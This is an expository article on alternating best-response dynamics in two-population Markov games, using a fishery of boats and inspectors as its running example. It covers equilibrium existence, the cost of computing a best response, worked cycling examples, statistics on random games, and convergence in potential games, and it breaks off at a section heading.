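# Alternating best responses in two-population Markov games: how the procedure works and when it reaches a Nash equilibrium

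## The game, the two populations and a single best response

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, takes place over a sequence of states. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, and their combined actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and economists, engineers and reinforcement learning researchers have used it since. For example, a Markov game can describe a fishery with two populations, boats and inspectors, where the state is the stock of fish. The boats decide how hard to fish, and the inspectors decide how closely to patrol. Next year's stock depends on both decisions.

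Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium in such a setting, a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither population could earn more by changing alone. Alternating best response is an obvious way to search for one. It optimises the boats' policy while the inspectors' policy stays fixed, then optimises the inspectors' policy against the boats' new one, and keeps taking turns. It belongs to a wider family, best-response dynamics, which includes every process whose policies jump to best responses or move towards them. If the procedure stops because neither side can improve on its turn, the policies form an equilibrium by definition. Whether it stops depends on the game. Each turn, however, is a problem with one decision-maker, and the theory of such problems is nearly complete.

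### The game written out

Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, define a two-player discounted Markov game by a finite set S of states, finite action sets A and B for the two players, payoff functions r₁(s,a,b) and r₂(s,a,b), transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,b), and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each player maximises the expected sum of its own payoffs, with the payoff k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a payoff ten steps ahead is weighted by about 0.35. The expected sums are the same if payoffs are undiscounted and the game instead stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, multiply the total by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single step's payoff without changing which of two totals is larger.

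A player might let its choice depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy is much simpler: it gives the probability of each action from the current state alone, so that π₁(a|s) is the probability that player 1 takes action a in state s. The value function V₁(s) of a pair of stationary policies is what player 1 expects to earn from state s onwards while both players keep to them. It solves a set of linear equations, one for each state:

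V₁(s) = Σ_a Σ_b π₁(a|s) π₂(b|s) [ r₁(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V₁(s′) ]

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a small example by hand. The game has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step, whatever the players do. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and player 2 loses what player 1 wins. In state 0, player 1 earns 1 if the two actions match and −1 if they differ. In state 1, player 1's first action earns 0 against player 2's first action and 3 against its second, while player 1's second action earns 2 and −1 respectively. If player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.8 in both states, and player 2 chooses its first action with probability 0.25 in both, player 1's average payoff is −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. Player 1's values then satisfy V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0), which gives V(0)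 = 6.71.

That is well above 4.74, the most that player 1 can guarantee itself in this game, because player 2 is responding poorly. If player 2 instead plays its best response, taking its second action in state 0 and its first in state 1, the same policy earns player 1 −1.26. A policy's value therefore depends on the opponent's policy too, and a high value is not evidence that either policy is good.

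A pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*) is a Nash equilibrium if, from every starting state, neither player can earn more by switching to another policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. The Nash gap is the sum of the two players' largest possible gains, and it measures how far a pair falls short of equilibrium.

How hard it is to reach an equilibrium depends largely on how the players' payoffs are related. In a zero-sum game, r₁ + r₂ = 0 in every state and for every pair of actions. In a common-payoff game, r₁ = r₂, and the players differ only in which part of the joint action each controls. In a Markov potential game, the players may earn different amounts, but whenever one player alone changes policy, a single function Φ of both policies changes by exactly as much as that player's value. For player 1, this means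 V₁(π₁′, π₂) − V₁(π₁, π₂) = Φ(π₁′, π₂) − Φ(π₁, π₂), and the same holds for player 2. With common payoffs, the shared value itself serves as Φ. A general-sum game assumes no relation between the payoffs. The fishery is of this kind, since boats and inspectors both lose if the stock collapses but have opposing interests over every fine.

### From a game to a decision process

Fix player 2's policy π₂ and look at the game from player 1's side. Player 1 takes action a in state s without seeing what player 2 does, but it knows the odds π₂(b|s). Its expected payoff for the step is therefore an average over player 2's actions,

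r̄(s,a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) r₁(s,a,b),

and the odds of the next state are the same kind of average,

P̄(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

Player 2 no longer appears in the notation, which now consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. These are the five items that Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists as the definition of a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a random environment. This particular process is called the induced decision process, and in it player 2 is part of player 1's environment.

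This step requires π₂ to be stationary. If player 2's action probabilities depended on the past, they could differ between two visits to the same state, and s would no longer contain everything player 1 needs to know. A finite memory can be added to the state. For example, against an opponent who copies player 1's last move, the state becomes the pair (s, last move). An opponent whose policy is changing is a more serious problem. Garrido-Merchán calls the claim that a learner in a game faces a decision process a "structural analogy", which holds when the other players' policies are fixed but not while they are learning. Alternating best response meets this condition because each side's policy stays fixed during the other's turn. The reduction is therefore exact within each turn, though the decision process changes from one turn to the next.

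A best response in this process never requires randomisation. For any guess V at the worth of each state, the worth of an action is its reward plus the discounted worth of where it leads, and one can form a new guess by taking the best action in every state:

(TV)(s) = max_a [ r̄(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

If two guesses differ by at most δ, the values they give each action differ by at most γδ, and so do the maxima. Applying T repeatedly therefore shrinks the difference between any two guesses towards zero, and every starting guess converges to the same function V*, the only one that T leaves unchanged. No policy can achieve more than V*, even if it randomizes or uses memory. At each step, its choice yields an average over the action values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, and discounting makes the remote future negligible.

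A policy earns V* if it picks, in each state, one action that attains the maximum. Such an action exists because A is finite. This policy is deterministic and stationary, and it is a best response from every starting state. When several actions tie, any mixture of them is also a best response, so there are often many best responses, and whoever runs the alternation has to choose one.

### A worked response

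In an example game with a single state, player 1 has two actions, U and D, and player 2 plays L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Player 1's action | Against L (probability 0.7) | Against R (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| U | pays 2, then the game ends | pays 0, then the game ends |
| D | pays 1, then the game continues | pays 1, then the game ends |

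Over one step, U is better, with an average payoff of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 compared with 1 for D. But after D the game continues with probability 0.7, and future payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a player who always chooses D earns V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × V = 1 + 0.63V. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.70, nearly twice the payoff from U, so D is the best response.

Value iteration applies T repeatedly, and in this example the preferred action changes from U to D after the first round. Starting from an estimate of 0, the first round gives U a value of 1.4 and D a value of 1, so U is better. The second round uses 1.4 as the value of continuing, which raises D to 1 + 0.63 × 1.4 = 1.88 and makes D better. The estimates then rise through 2.19 and 2.38 towards 2.70. Policy iteration, another standard method, takes fewer steps here. It evaluates a whole policy, switches to whichever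 actions look better under the resulting values, and repeats. U is worth 1.4 and D followed by U is worth 1.88, so the method switches to D, finds that D is worth 2.70 and stops.

A less patient player would have a different best response, because the value of D, 1/(1 − 0.7γ), is below 1.4 when γ is less than about 0.41. When γ is 0.9, maximising the immediate payoff in each state does not give a best response, so a method that does this is not the alternating best-response procedure.

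### What the 0.7 means when the opponent is a population

If player 2 is a population, its 0.7 probability of playing L can arise in two ways. Every member may follow the same mixed policy, randomising independently and choosing L with probability 0.7. Or 70% of the members may always play L and the other 30% always play R, so that the population as a whole acts as a mixed policy even though no member randomises.

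Suppose that 70% of the second population always play L and 30% always play R. Over a single step, player 1 cannot distinguish this population from one in which every member plays L with probability 0.7. The same is true over several steps if player 1 meets a fresh member at every step, because each meeting is then an independent draw, and D is worth 2.70 in either case. If player 1 instead faces the same habitual player until the game ends, D yields 1 at every step against an L-player, for a value of 10, but yields 1 only once against an R-player. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, almost three times as high, because an opponent who plays L once will keep playing it. A mixture of stationary policies is generally not a stationary policy, and the formulas for r̄ and P̄ do not apply to it. The problem can still be solved, but the state must then include player 1's belief about which type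 of opponent it has met.

The averages are also correct only if payoffs come from encounters between individuals, or at least change in proportion to the shares. They fail, for example, if a patrol succeeds only when more than half the inspectors join it. A 70% turnout then guarantees success, but the average would weight success by 0.7 and failure by 0.3. In such a game, the action has to be the share itself.

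The best policy for a population acting as one player may not be an equilibrium among its members. Suppose a boat gains 1 by fishing hard, and every boat in the fleet loses 2 times the share of boats that fish hard. If the fleet decides as one player, it holds back, because each boat gets 1 − 2 = −1 when all fish hard and 0 when none do. But a single boat in a large fleet hardly changes the share, so it gains about 1 by fishing hard whatever the others do. If the boats decide separately, they all fish hard and end up at −1. Treating a population as one player is exact if one authority sets the policy for all its members. It is also exact if members affect only the other population and not each other, because switching then gives a member the same payoff whether it switches alone or with the rest. Outside those cases, an equilibrium between the two populations is not a reliable guide to what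 individual members would want to do.

### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

A classical theorem guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium in one-shot games with finitely many players and actions. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that it does not carry over directly to Markov games, because policies that may depend on the whole history form an infinite-dimensional set. Restricting the players to stationary policies reduces the dimension, but a player's payoff is neither concave nor even quasi-concave in its own stationary policy, and the usual proofs rely on one or the other.

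The U/D game shows that concavity can fail. If player 1 chooses D with probability p at every step, its value V satisfies V = p(1 + 0.63V) + (1 − p) × 1.4, so V = (1.4 − 0.4p)/(1 − 0.63p). This is 1.40 at p = 0 and 2.70 at p = 1, but at p = ½ it is only 1.75, below the midpoint of 2.05. Concavity fails because p applies at every step, so choosing D today is worth more to a player who will choose it again tomorrow.

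Quasi-concavity, the weaker property, would require that a policy halfway between two others never does worse than both. It can fail with only two states. Suppose that in the first state player 1 can either stop with a reward of 0.9 or move on, with no reward, to a second state where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that moves on and then takes the better action is worth 0.9. A policy that stops at once and prescribes the worse action in the second state is also worth 0.9, because player 1 never reaches that state. The policy halfway between these two moves on half the time and then takes either action with equal probability, so it is worth only 0.45.

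The problem in this example goes away if we require policies to be best from every state, including states that play would not reach. This rules out the second of the two optimal policies, because it does badly in the second state. The remaining policies all choose the winning action there and mix in any proportion between stopping and moving on, so any mixture of them is also best from every state. In general, a stationary policy is best from every state exactly when, in each state, it puts weight only on actions that attain the maximum in the equation for V*. These policies form a convex set. A fixed-point proof needs convexity only for the set of best policies, so it does not need quasi-concavity, which would make the set of policies above any payoff level convex.

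The set of best responses to π₂ is never empty and always convex. Because r̄, P̄ and V* all change continuously with π₂, if a sequence of policies π₂ converges and best responses to them also converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Fink proved in 1964 that such stationary equilibria exist for any finite number of players; Garrido-Merchán credits Takahashi with the result in the same year. Baudin and Laraki also describe the equilibrium as a fixed point, at which each player's policy solves the decision process that the others' policies induce.

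A stationary equilibrium also withstands non-stationary deviations. Against a stationary opponent, player 1 faces an ordinary decision process, so it gains nothing from memory or randomisation. Baudin and Laraki therefore state that a stationary pair is an equilibrium if and only if neither player can gain from a deterministic stationary deviation. Player 1 has |A|^|S| such deviations, which quickly becomes too many to list, but computing one best response is enough to check them all.

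There are also equilibria in policies with memory, often many. For a game with one state, the folk theorem of repeated games shows that nearly every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium outcome when γ is large enough. A search among stationary policies misses all the equilibria that need memory.

The theorem also does not provide a way to find an equilibrium. Alternating best response iterates the best-response map, which has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem, but the iteration may not reach one. In matching pennies, for example, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads and tails with equal probability, so a procedure that always responds with a deterministic policy cannot reach it.

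### What one exact response costs

Forming r̄ and P̄ takes a number of multiplications proportional to |S|²|A||B|. Finding the best response is then a linear program, that is, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Treat the worths V(s) as unknowns and minimise their sum, subject to

V(s) ≥ r̄(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any V that meets these constraints is at least V* in every state, because applying T never raises it and repeated application converges to V*. The smallest admissible V is therefore V*, and the best actions are those whose constraints hold with equality there. The program has |S| unknowns and |S||A| constraints. For the U/D game, the program is to minimise V subject to V ≥ 1.4 and V ≥ 1 + 0.63V. The second constraint requires V ≥ 2.70, so the minimum is 2.70.

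In the dual of this linear program, the unknowns x(s,a) are the expected discounted number of times that player 1 takes action a in state s. Player 1's payoff is the sum of x(s,a) r̄(s,a), which is linear in x, so the curvature in the previous section comes from describing behaviour by probabilities instead of frequencies. The whole game still does not reduce to a one-shot game with linear payoffs, because the frequencies available to player 1 depend on player 2's policy.

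Bounds on the computation's running time differ in whether they depend on the length of the numbers in the input. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that linear programs have had "weakly polynomial" algorithms since Khachiyan's 1979 work on the ellipsoid method. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the program and the number of bits needed to write down its data, so longer numbers mean more arithmetic operations as well as slower ones. For an algorithm to be strongly polynomial, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) requires that the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons depend only on how many numbers the input contains, and that the numbers computed along the way not grow too long.

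In Markov decision processes, the number of rounds value iteration needs to find an optimal policy can depend on the digits of the payoffs and on the discount factor. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) proves that no polynomial in the number of states and actions bounds this number. For example, suppose a player chooses between a sure payment of 9.99 and a stream of 1 per step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Starting from 0, value iteration needs 66 rounds before its estimate of the stream passes 9.99. If the payment is 9.999, it needs 88, and each further nine adds about 22 rounds, although the number of states and actions stays the same.

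Policy iteration does better at a fixed discount factor, where its bound is strongly polynomial, but the bound gets worse as γ approaches 1. The usual version, Howard's, updates all states at once. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) constructed deterministic processes with N states and at most two actions per state on which Howard's version steps through its policies like a binary counter and takes a number of rounds exponential in N. The discount factor in their construction is extremely close to 1. Dantzig's rule, which changes only the action with the largest improvement and then re-evaluates, is strongly polynomial on deterministic processes for any discount factor.

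*An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it an open question whether any algorithm can solve discounted decision processes in general in strongly polynomial time. On 20 October 2026 Dadush and colleagues still described the same question for linear programming as open. On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and Huiberts and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, both reported it within days. Since a best response is a linear program, the algorithm also answers the 2016 question. The number of arithmetic operations for one exact response is polynomial in |S|, |A| and |B|, however close γ is to 1 and however many digits the payoffs have.

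This helps when players are very patient, with γ close to 1. It changes little at γ = 0.9, because policy iteration already had a guarantee there. It also requires the game to be written down explicitly. If the game is too large for that, a population has to learn its response from experience and gets only an approximate one.

A fast algorithm for computing a best response does not guarantee a fast way to find an equilibrium. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that, in two-player discounted games, fixing an optimal policy for one side leaves a decision process whose value can be computed in polynomial time. All the difficulty lies in finding that optimal policy. Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for one such equilibrium problem, the zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, where the players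 move one at a time. Alternating best response finds its policies by computing one response after another, and the time bound on a single response does not limit how many responses it needs.

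## Running the alternation: settling, cycling and the effect of order

Alternating best response solves a sequence of one-player problems of the kind just described. It runs as follows, where π₁ and π₂ are the two populations' current policies.

1. Choose a starting policy for each population and decide which one moves first. Here it is population 1.
2. Hold π₂ fixed, form the induced decision process and compute its optimal values V*.
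3. If π₁ already earns V* from every state, keep it. Otherwise replace it with a deterministic policy that attains the maximum in every state. Where several actions tie, take the one listed first.
4. Hold π₁ fixed and give population 2 its turn in the same way.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when a population keeps its policy on any turn after the first, or when the same pair of policies comes up again with the same population to move.

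After the first turn, the procedure can stop as soon as one population keeps its policy. The other population has just responded to that policy, so the pair is an equilibrium. This requires exact best responses, and approximate ones need a more careful test.

### The choices at each step

The first mover's starting policy rarely matters, because the first turn replaces it. It can matter when best responses tie, because the first mover may then keep the policy it started with. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, note that in the one-shot games they study, the second mover's starting action alone determines where the run ends.

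Whether the run reaches an equilibrium can depend on who moves first. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, give an example of a one-shot game in which two players, Row and Column, each have four actions. When Row starts at its third action and Column at its second, the run reaches an equilibrium in one step if Column moves first, but falls into a cycle if Row does.

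The procedure needs a rule for breaking ties between best responses, and a poorly chosen rule can make a run leave an equilibrium. In the game below, each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Bottom and Left form an equilibrium, although player 1 would do equally well with Top. If player 1 always takes the first-listed best response, it answers Left with Top. Player 2 then moves to Right, player 1 to Bottom and player 2 back to Left, and the run cycles forever, passing through the equilibrium each time. Step 3 prevents this by requiring players to keep a policy that is already optimal, so player 1 stays at Bottom once the run reaches Bottom and Left.

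### Why a run must settle or cycle

Population 1 has |A|^|S| deterministic stationary policies, and population 2 has |B|^|S|. Once the tie rule is fixed, the current pair of policies and the population whose turn it is determine the rest of the run. There are at most 2|A|^|S||B|^|S| such combinations, so a long enough run must repeat one and then go through the same sequence again. If the repeating sequence contains only one pair, neither population changes its policy and the pair is an equilibrium. Otherwise the run cycles forever. A mixed starting policy adds one possible policy for its population, so the number of combinations is still finite.

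If a run starts from deterministic policies, all its later policies are deterministic too. It therefore has to cycle in any game where every equilibrium requires randomisation, such as matching pennies.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) represents a one-shot game with unique best responses as a graph with an arrow from each action to the other player's best response. Exactly one arrow leaves each action, so two runs that meet stay together, and two different cycles never share an action. A deterministic equilibrium is a pair of actions whose arrows point at each other. The same holds for a Markov game, with deterministic policies in place of actions. If each side has K policies, a run uses each policy at most once before repeating, so it repeats within about 2K turns. But K grows exponentially with the number of states.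 With four actions in each of ten states, K is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

Work on Markov games often uses a condition called weak acyclicity. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) calls a game weakly acyclic if, from every pair of deterministic policies, some sequence of strictly improving best responses by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Such a game may still contain cycles. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) adds that if a game has no cycles, every such sequence must end at an equilibrium.

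These conditions are equivalent for two populations with unique best responses. At any point on a cycle, the population that moved last is playing its best response, so only the other can move, and it has just one best response. Play therefore cannot leave the cycle, and a game that contains a cycle is not weakly acyclic. Play can leave a cycle only if some best responses are tied or there are more than two players.

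### Alternating and simultaneous updates

In a coordination game, two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 starts at A and player 2 at B. Under alternation, player 1 switches to B, player 2 has no reason to change, and the run ends. If both respond at once, player 1 switches to B just as player 2 switches to A. They still fail to match, so they keep swapping forever, with a payoff of 0.

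A simultaneous run between two players consists of two alternating runs that never affect each other. Player 1's choice in round 3 responds to player 2's choice in round 2, which responded to player 1's choice in round 1. Player 1's choices in odd-numbered rounds and player 2's choices in even-numbered rounds therefore make up one alternating run, and the remaining choices make up the other. In the coordination game, one run has settled on A and the other on B, and each round pairs a choice from one run with a choice from the other. Pairing player 1's choice in one round with player 2's choice in the next gives an equilibrium.

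Another remedy is inertia, where each player randomly skips some of its updates. If each skips half the time, the probability that exactly one moves in a given round is ½, so the mismatch lasts two rounds on average. Best responses with inertia eventually settle in every weakly acyclic one-shot game, a known result that Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) use in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*.

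Inertia cannot stop the cycling in matching pennies, where player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. If player 2 starts at heads, player 1 answers with heads, player 2 moves to tails, player 1 follows to tails, and player 2 returns to heads. Simultaneous updates visit the same four action pairs in the same order, because in each pair only the losing player wants to change.

### A two-state game in which every run cycles

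Cycles can occur without the hidden moves and opposed interests of matching pennies. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives an example with two states. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has one in state 2, so both always know the state and what the other has done. The player with the choice either keeps the game in its current state or moves it to the other. The discount factor γ is ¾.

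| State | Choice | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each player has two deterministic policies, always keep and always send. If player 1 always sends and player 2 holds the token, player 2 can keep it and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4. If player 2 always sends instead, it earns nothing on that step but receives 3 when player 1 returns the token. Player 2's values then satisfy V₂(2) = ¾V₂(1) and V₂(1) = 3 + ¾V₂(2), so V₂(2) = 36/7 ≈ 5.14. This is more than 4, so player 2 sends.

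Player 1 now faces an opponent who always sends. If player 1 keeps the token, it earns 1 at every step, for a value of 4. If it continues to send, the token goes back and forth and player 1 never earns anything, so player 1 switches to keeping.

Player 2 can no longer expect the token back, so sending it would be worth 0. Keeping it is worth 4, so player 2 switches to keeping as well. But player 1 earns 3 at every step while player 2 keeps the token. Those earnings are worth 3/(1 − ¾) = 12 once they begin, or ¾ × 12 = 9 at the time player 1 sends the token, compared with 4 for keeping it. Player 1 therefore goes back to sending, and the cycle restarts.

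The four turns pass through all four pairs of deterministic policies. None of these pairs is an equilibrium, and every deterministic start leads into the same cycle. A stationary equilibrium must still exist, so at least one player must randomise in it. If the other player used a deterministic policy, the first would have a strict best response, which would also be deterministic. Both players must therefore randomise, and each does so only if keeping and sending have the same value for it.

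Let player 1 send with probability p and player 2 with probability q. When player 1 holds the token, keeping it is worth 1 + ¾V₁(1). If player 1 is indifferent, this equals V₁(1), so V₁(1) = 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so ¾V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3. The value in state 2 also depends on what player 2 does there:

V₁(2) = (1 − q)(3 + ¾V₁(2)) + q × ¾V₁(1) = 7(1 − q) + 3q = 7 − 4q

Setting 7 − 4q equal to 16/3 gives q = 5/12.

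The same reasoning for player 2 gives V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. When player 1 holds the token,

V₂(1) = p(3 + ¾V₂(2)) + (1 − p) × ¾V₂(1) = 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p

and so p = 2/3. Each equation has a single solution, so this is the only stationary equilibrium: player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

These equilibrium numbers differ from those of a one-shot game over the four deterministic pairs because the players randomise afresh at every step. If each player instead drew a policy at the outset and stuck to it, player 1 would be indifferent when 9(1 − q) = 4, so q = 5/9, and player 2 when 5.14p = 4, so p = 7/9. The equilibrium can't be inferred from the cycle either, since each player spends half the cycle sending and half keeping.

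The run cycles even if it starts close to the equilibrium. If player 2 sends with probability 0.41, just under 5/12, always sending earns player 1 about 4.06, compared with 4 for keeping. Even with this small difference, player 1's best response is to send every time, so the run is back in the cycle one turn later. Rules that adjust the probabilities gradually can do better. In experiments on this kind of game, *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) found that two of the learning rules it compared, RM++ and OMWU, reached the stationary equilibrium.

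Zinkevich and colleagues used the game mainly to prove a limitation of methods based on value iteration. They also generated small turn-taking games at random and found that up to 5% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, depending on the number of states and actions.

### How often runs settle in random one-shot games

Most evidence on the frequency of cycles comes from one-shot games with random payoffs. The usual design gives each of two players m actions and draws every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The payoffs then stay fixed while the players alternate best responses from a random start. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for the probability that such a run settles. The table compares the formula's values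 with the share of games that have at least one pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises.

| Actions per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Runs that settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 48% |
| 30 | 64% | 30% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% |

As m grows, the share of games with a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, while the chance of settling falls roughly as √(π/m). Large games usually have an equilibrium that alternation could reach, but most runs enter a cycle first.

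The reason resembles the birthday problem. Each new response has a 1/m chance of completing an equilibrium. After t turns, each player has used about t/2 actions, so the next response has about a t/(2m) chance of repeating an earlier one and closing a loop. After the first few turns, closing a longer cycle is more likely than finding an equilibrium. Runs typically last a number of turns proportional to √m, and each turn has a 1/m chance of success, so the overall chance of reaching an equilibrium is proportional to 1/√m. Runs are therefore short even when they fail. With 100 actions per player, half of runs have started to repeat within about 17 turns.

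Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, proved a similar bound and found that a less demanding rule does much better. The rule picks a player at random and switches it to a random action that improves its payoff, not necessarily the best one. As the number of actions grows, this process almost always reaches a pure equilibrium if one exists. The reason is that a player usually has many improving actions but only one best response. A trap would have to include every improving move by either player from each of its action pairs, and such sets are rare.

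The relation between the players' payoffs matters even more than the number of actions. When the players have ten actions each and identical payoffs, every run settles, and Karelas and colleagues' formulas give an average of 5.3 pure equilibria per game. In zero-sum games of the same size, only about one in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium, so almost every run cycles. Pangallo and colleagues varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs and found that, with ten actions and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycles. With 30 actions and independent payoffs, 16% had no cycles, 36% had no pure equilibrium, and the remaining 48% had both, so whether a run settled or cycled in those games depended on where it started.

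In very large games, a small common interest can be enough for the alternation to reach an equilibrium. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games in which, at each pair of actions, player 2 gets the same payoff as player 1 with probability p and an independent one otherwise. For any p above zero, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of actions grows. Player 1's best response gives it a payoff close to the maximum possible. With probability p, player 2 gets the same payoff, and about half the time this is the best it can get. Each turn therefore has a chance of roughly p/2 of ending at an equilibrium, however many actions there are. If p is 0.01, reaching one takes around 200 turns, and runs last that long without starting to cycle only if each player has tens of thousands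 of actions.

Alternation can settle on an equilibrium that is far from the best. Collevecchio and colleagues studied random potential games, in which the order of a single function's values determines both players' preferences. Their results for large games imply that with 100 actions per player there are about 50 pure equilibria, and that alternation reaches on average about the 22nd best, only slightly better than picking one of the 50 at random.

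Best-response cycles also help predict how often other learning procedures fail to converge. Pangallo and colleagues ran six learning rules, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points each. They grouped games with the same set of cycles and equilibria, then compared how often each rule failed to converge with the share of actions on best-response attractors that belonged to cycles. The weighted R² was above 0.75 for every rule. Fictitious play failed less often than this share would predict, because it can also converge to mixed equilibria.

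None of these percentages carries over directly to Markov games. A Markov game can be written as a one-shot game by treating each deterministic policy as an action, but its payoffs are far from independent. Two policies that differ in a single state usually give similar payoffs, and one best response optimises over all states together. Real games are not random draws either, as Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge. The random-game results are better evidence of what drives cycling, such as conflict between the players' payoffs, than of how often a particular fishery model will cycle.

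### The order of moves in random games

With two players, the order of turns hardly matters once someone has moved first. If a coin toss decides who moves next, a player who gets two turns in a row has nothing to change on the second, so the run visits the same pairs as under strict alternation. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that the chance of settling is the same but the random order takes about twice as many turns.

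The order of play matters when there are three or more players. Heinrich and colleagues proved that under a fixed rotation, the chance of settling then falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows. In their simulations of 10,000 games for each combination of players and actions, runs with the next player chosen at random settled in close to 63% of games, nearly every game that had a pure equilibrium. With three players, two may want to change at the same point on a cycle, so a random order can escape a cycle that traps a fixed rotation. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) had already proved the result for random order when many players have two actions each.

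Johnston and colleagues studied how often such an exit exists. They proved that in all but about 1.3% of three-player games with many actions and at least one pure equilibrium, every pure equilibrium can be reached from every non-equilibrium point by best responses in some order. For two players, the share of games with this property falls to zero as the number of actions grows. Choosing the next population at random would therefore be a sensible precaution if the fishery model gained a third population, such as fish buyers, but with only boats and inspectors it would just slow the run down.

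Shared interests help alternating play settle, but they tend to make two players cycle when they update simultaneously. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied random games in which both players in effect maximise the same function, so alternation always settles. They proved that when two players with enough actions respond simultaneously, the run enters a two-step cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. As in the coordination game, this happens because the two interleaved alternating runs each settle, but usually at different equilibria. In 10,000 simulated games with 50 actions per player, the cycling persisted when payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. With three or four players, simultaneous updates usually reached an equilibrium in their simulations.

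## Games in which alternation settles: common payoffs, potentials and complements

If two populations have the same payoffs, every best response raises the payoff of both. The run therefore cannot return to a pair of policies it has left, and it has to stop. The same argument works for unequal payoffs if a single function increases whenever either population improves its own payoff.

### Climbing a potential

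In a Markov potential game, when one player alone changes policy, the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's value. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require this from every starting state s, with a function Φ_s for each. Player 1's value is then Φ_s plus a term that depends only on player 2's policy, so player 1's best response to that policy also maximises Φ_s against it.

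Suppose population 1 is about to move and its current policy is not a best response. Its new policy is optimal from every state, so V₁ does not fall in any state and rises in at least one. Φ_s changes by the same amount as V₁ in each state, so the sum of Φ_s over all states rises. The same holds on population 2's turns. A run that starts from deterministic policies therefore cannot cycle, so it must settle at an equilibrium.

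This also proves that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove the same result by starting at a maximum of Φ and replacing the players' policies with deterministic ones, one player at a time, while keeping Φ at its maximum. A game whose only equilibria are mixed, such as matching pennies, therefore has no potential.

The proof uses only the direction of each change, so alternation also settles in games with an ordinal potential, where Φ_s rises exactly when the mover's value rises, though perhaps by a different amount. One example is a common-payoff game in which one population counts its earnings in euros and the other in yen.

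### A potential in every state is not enough

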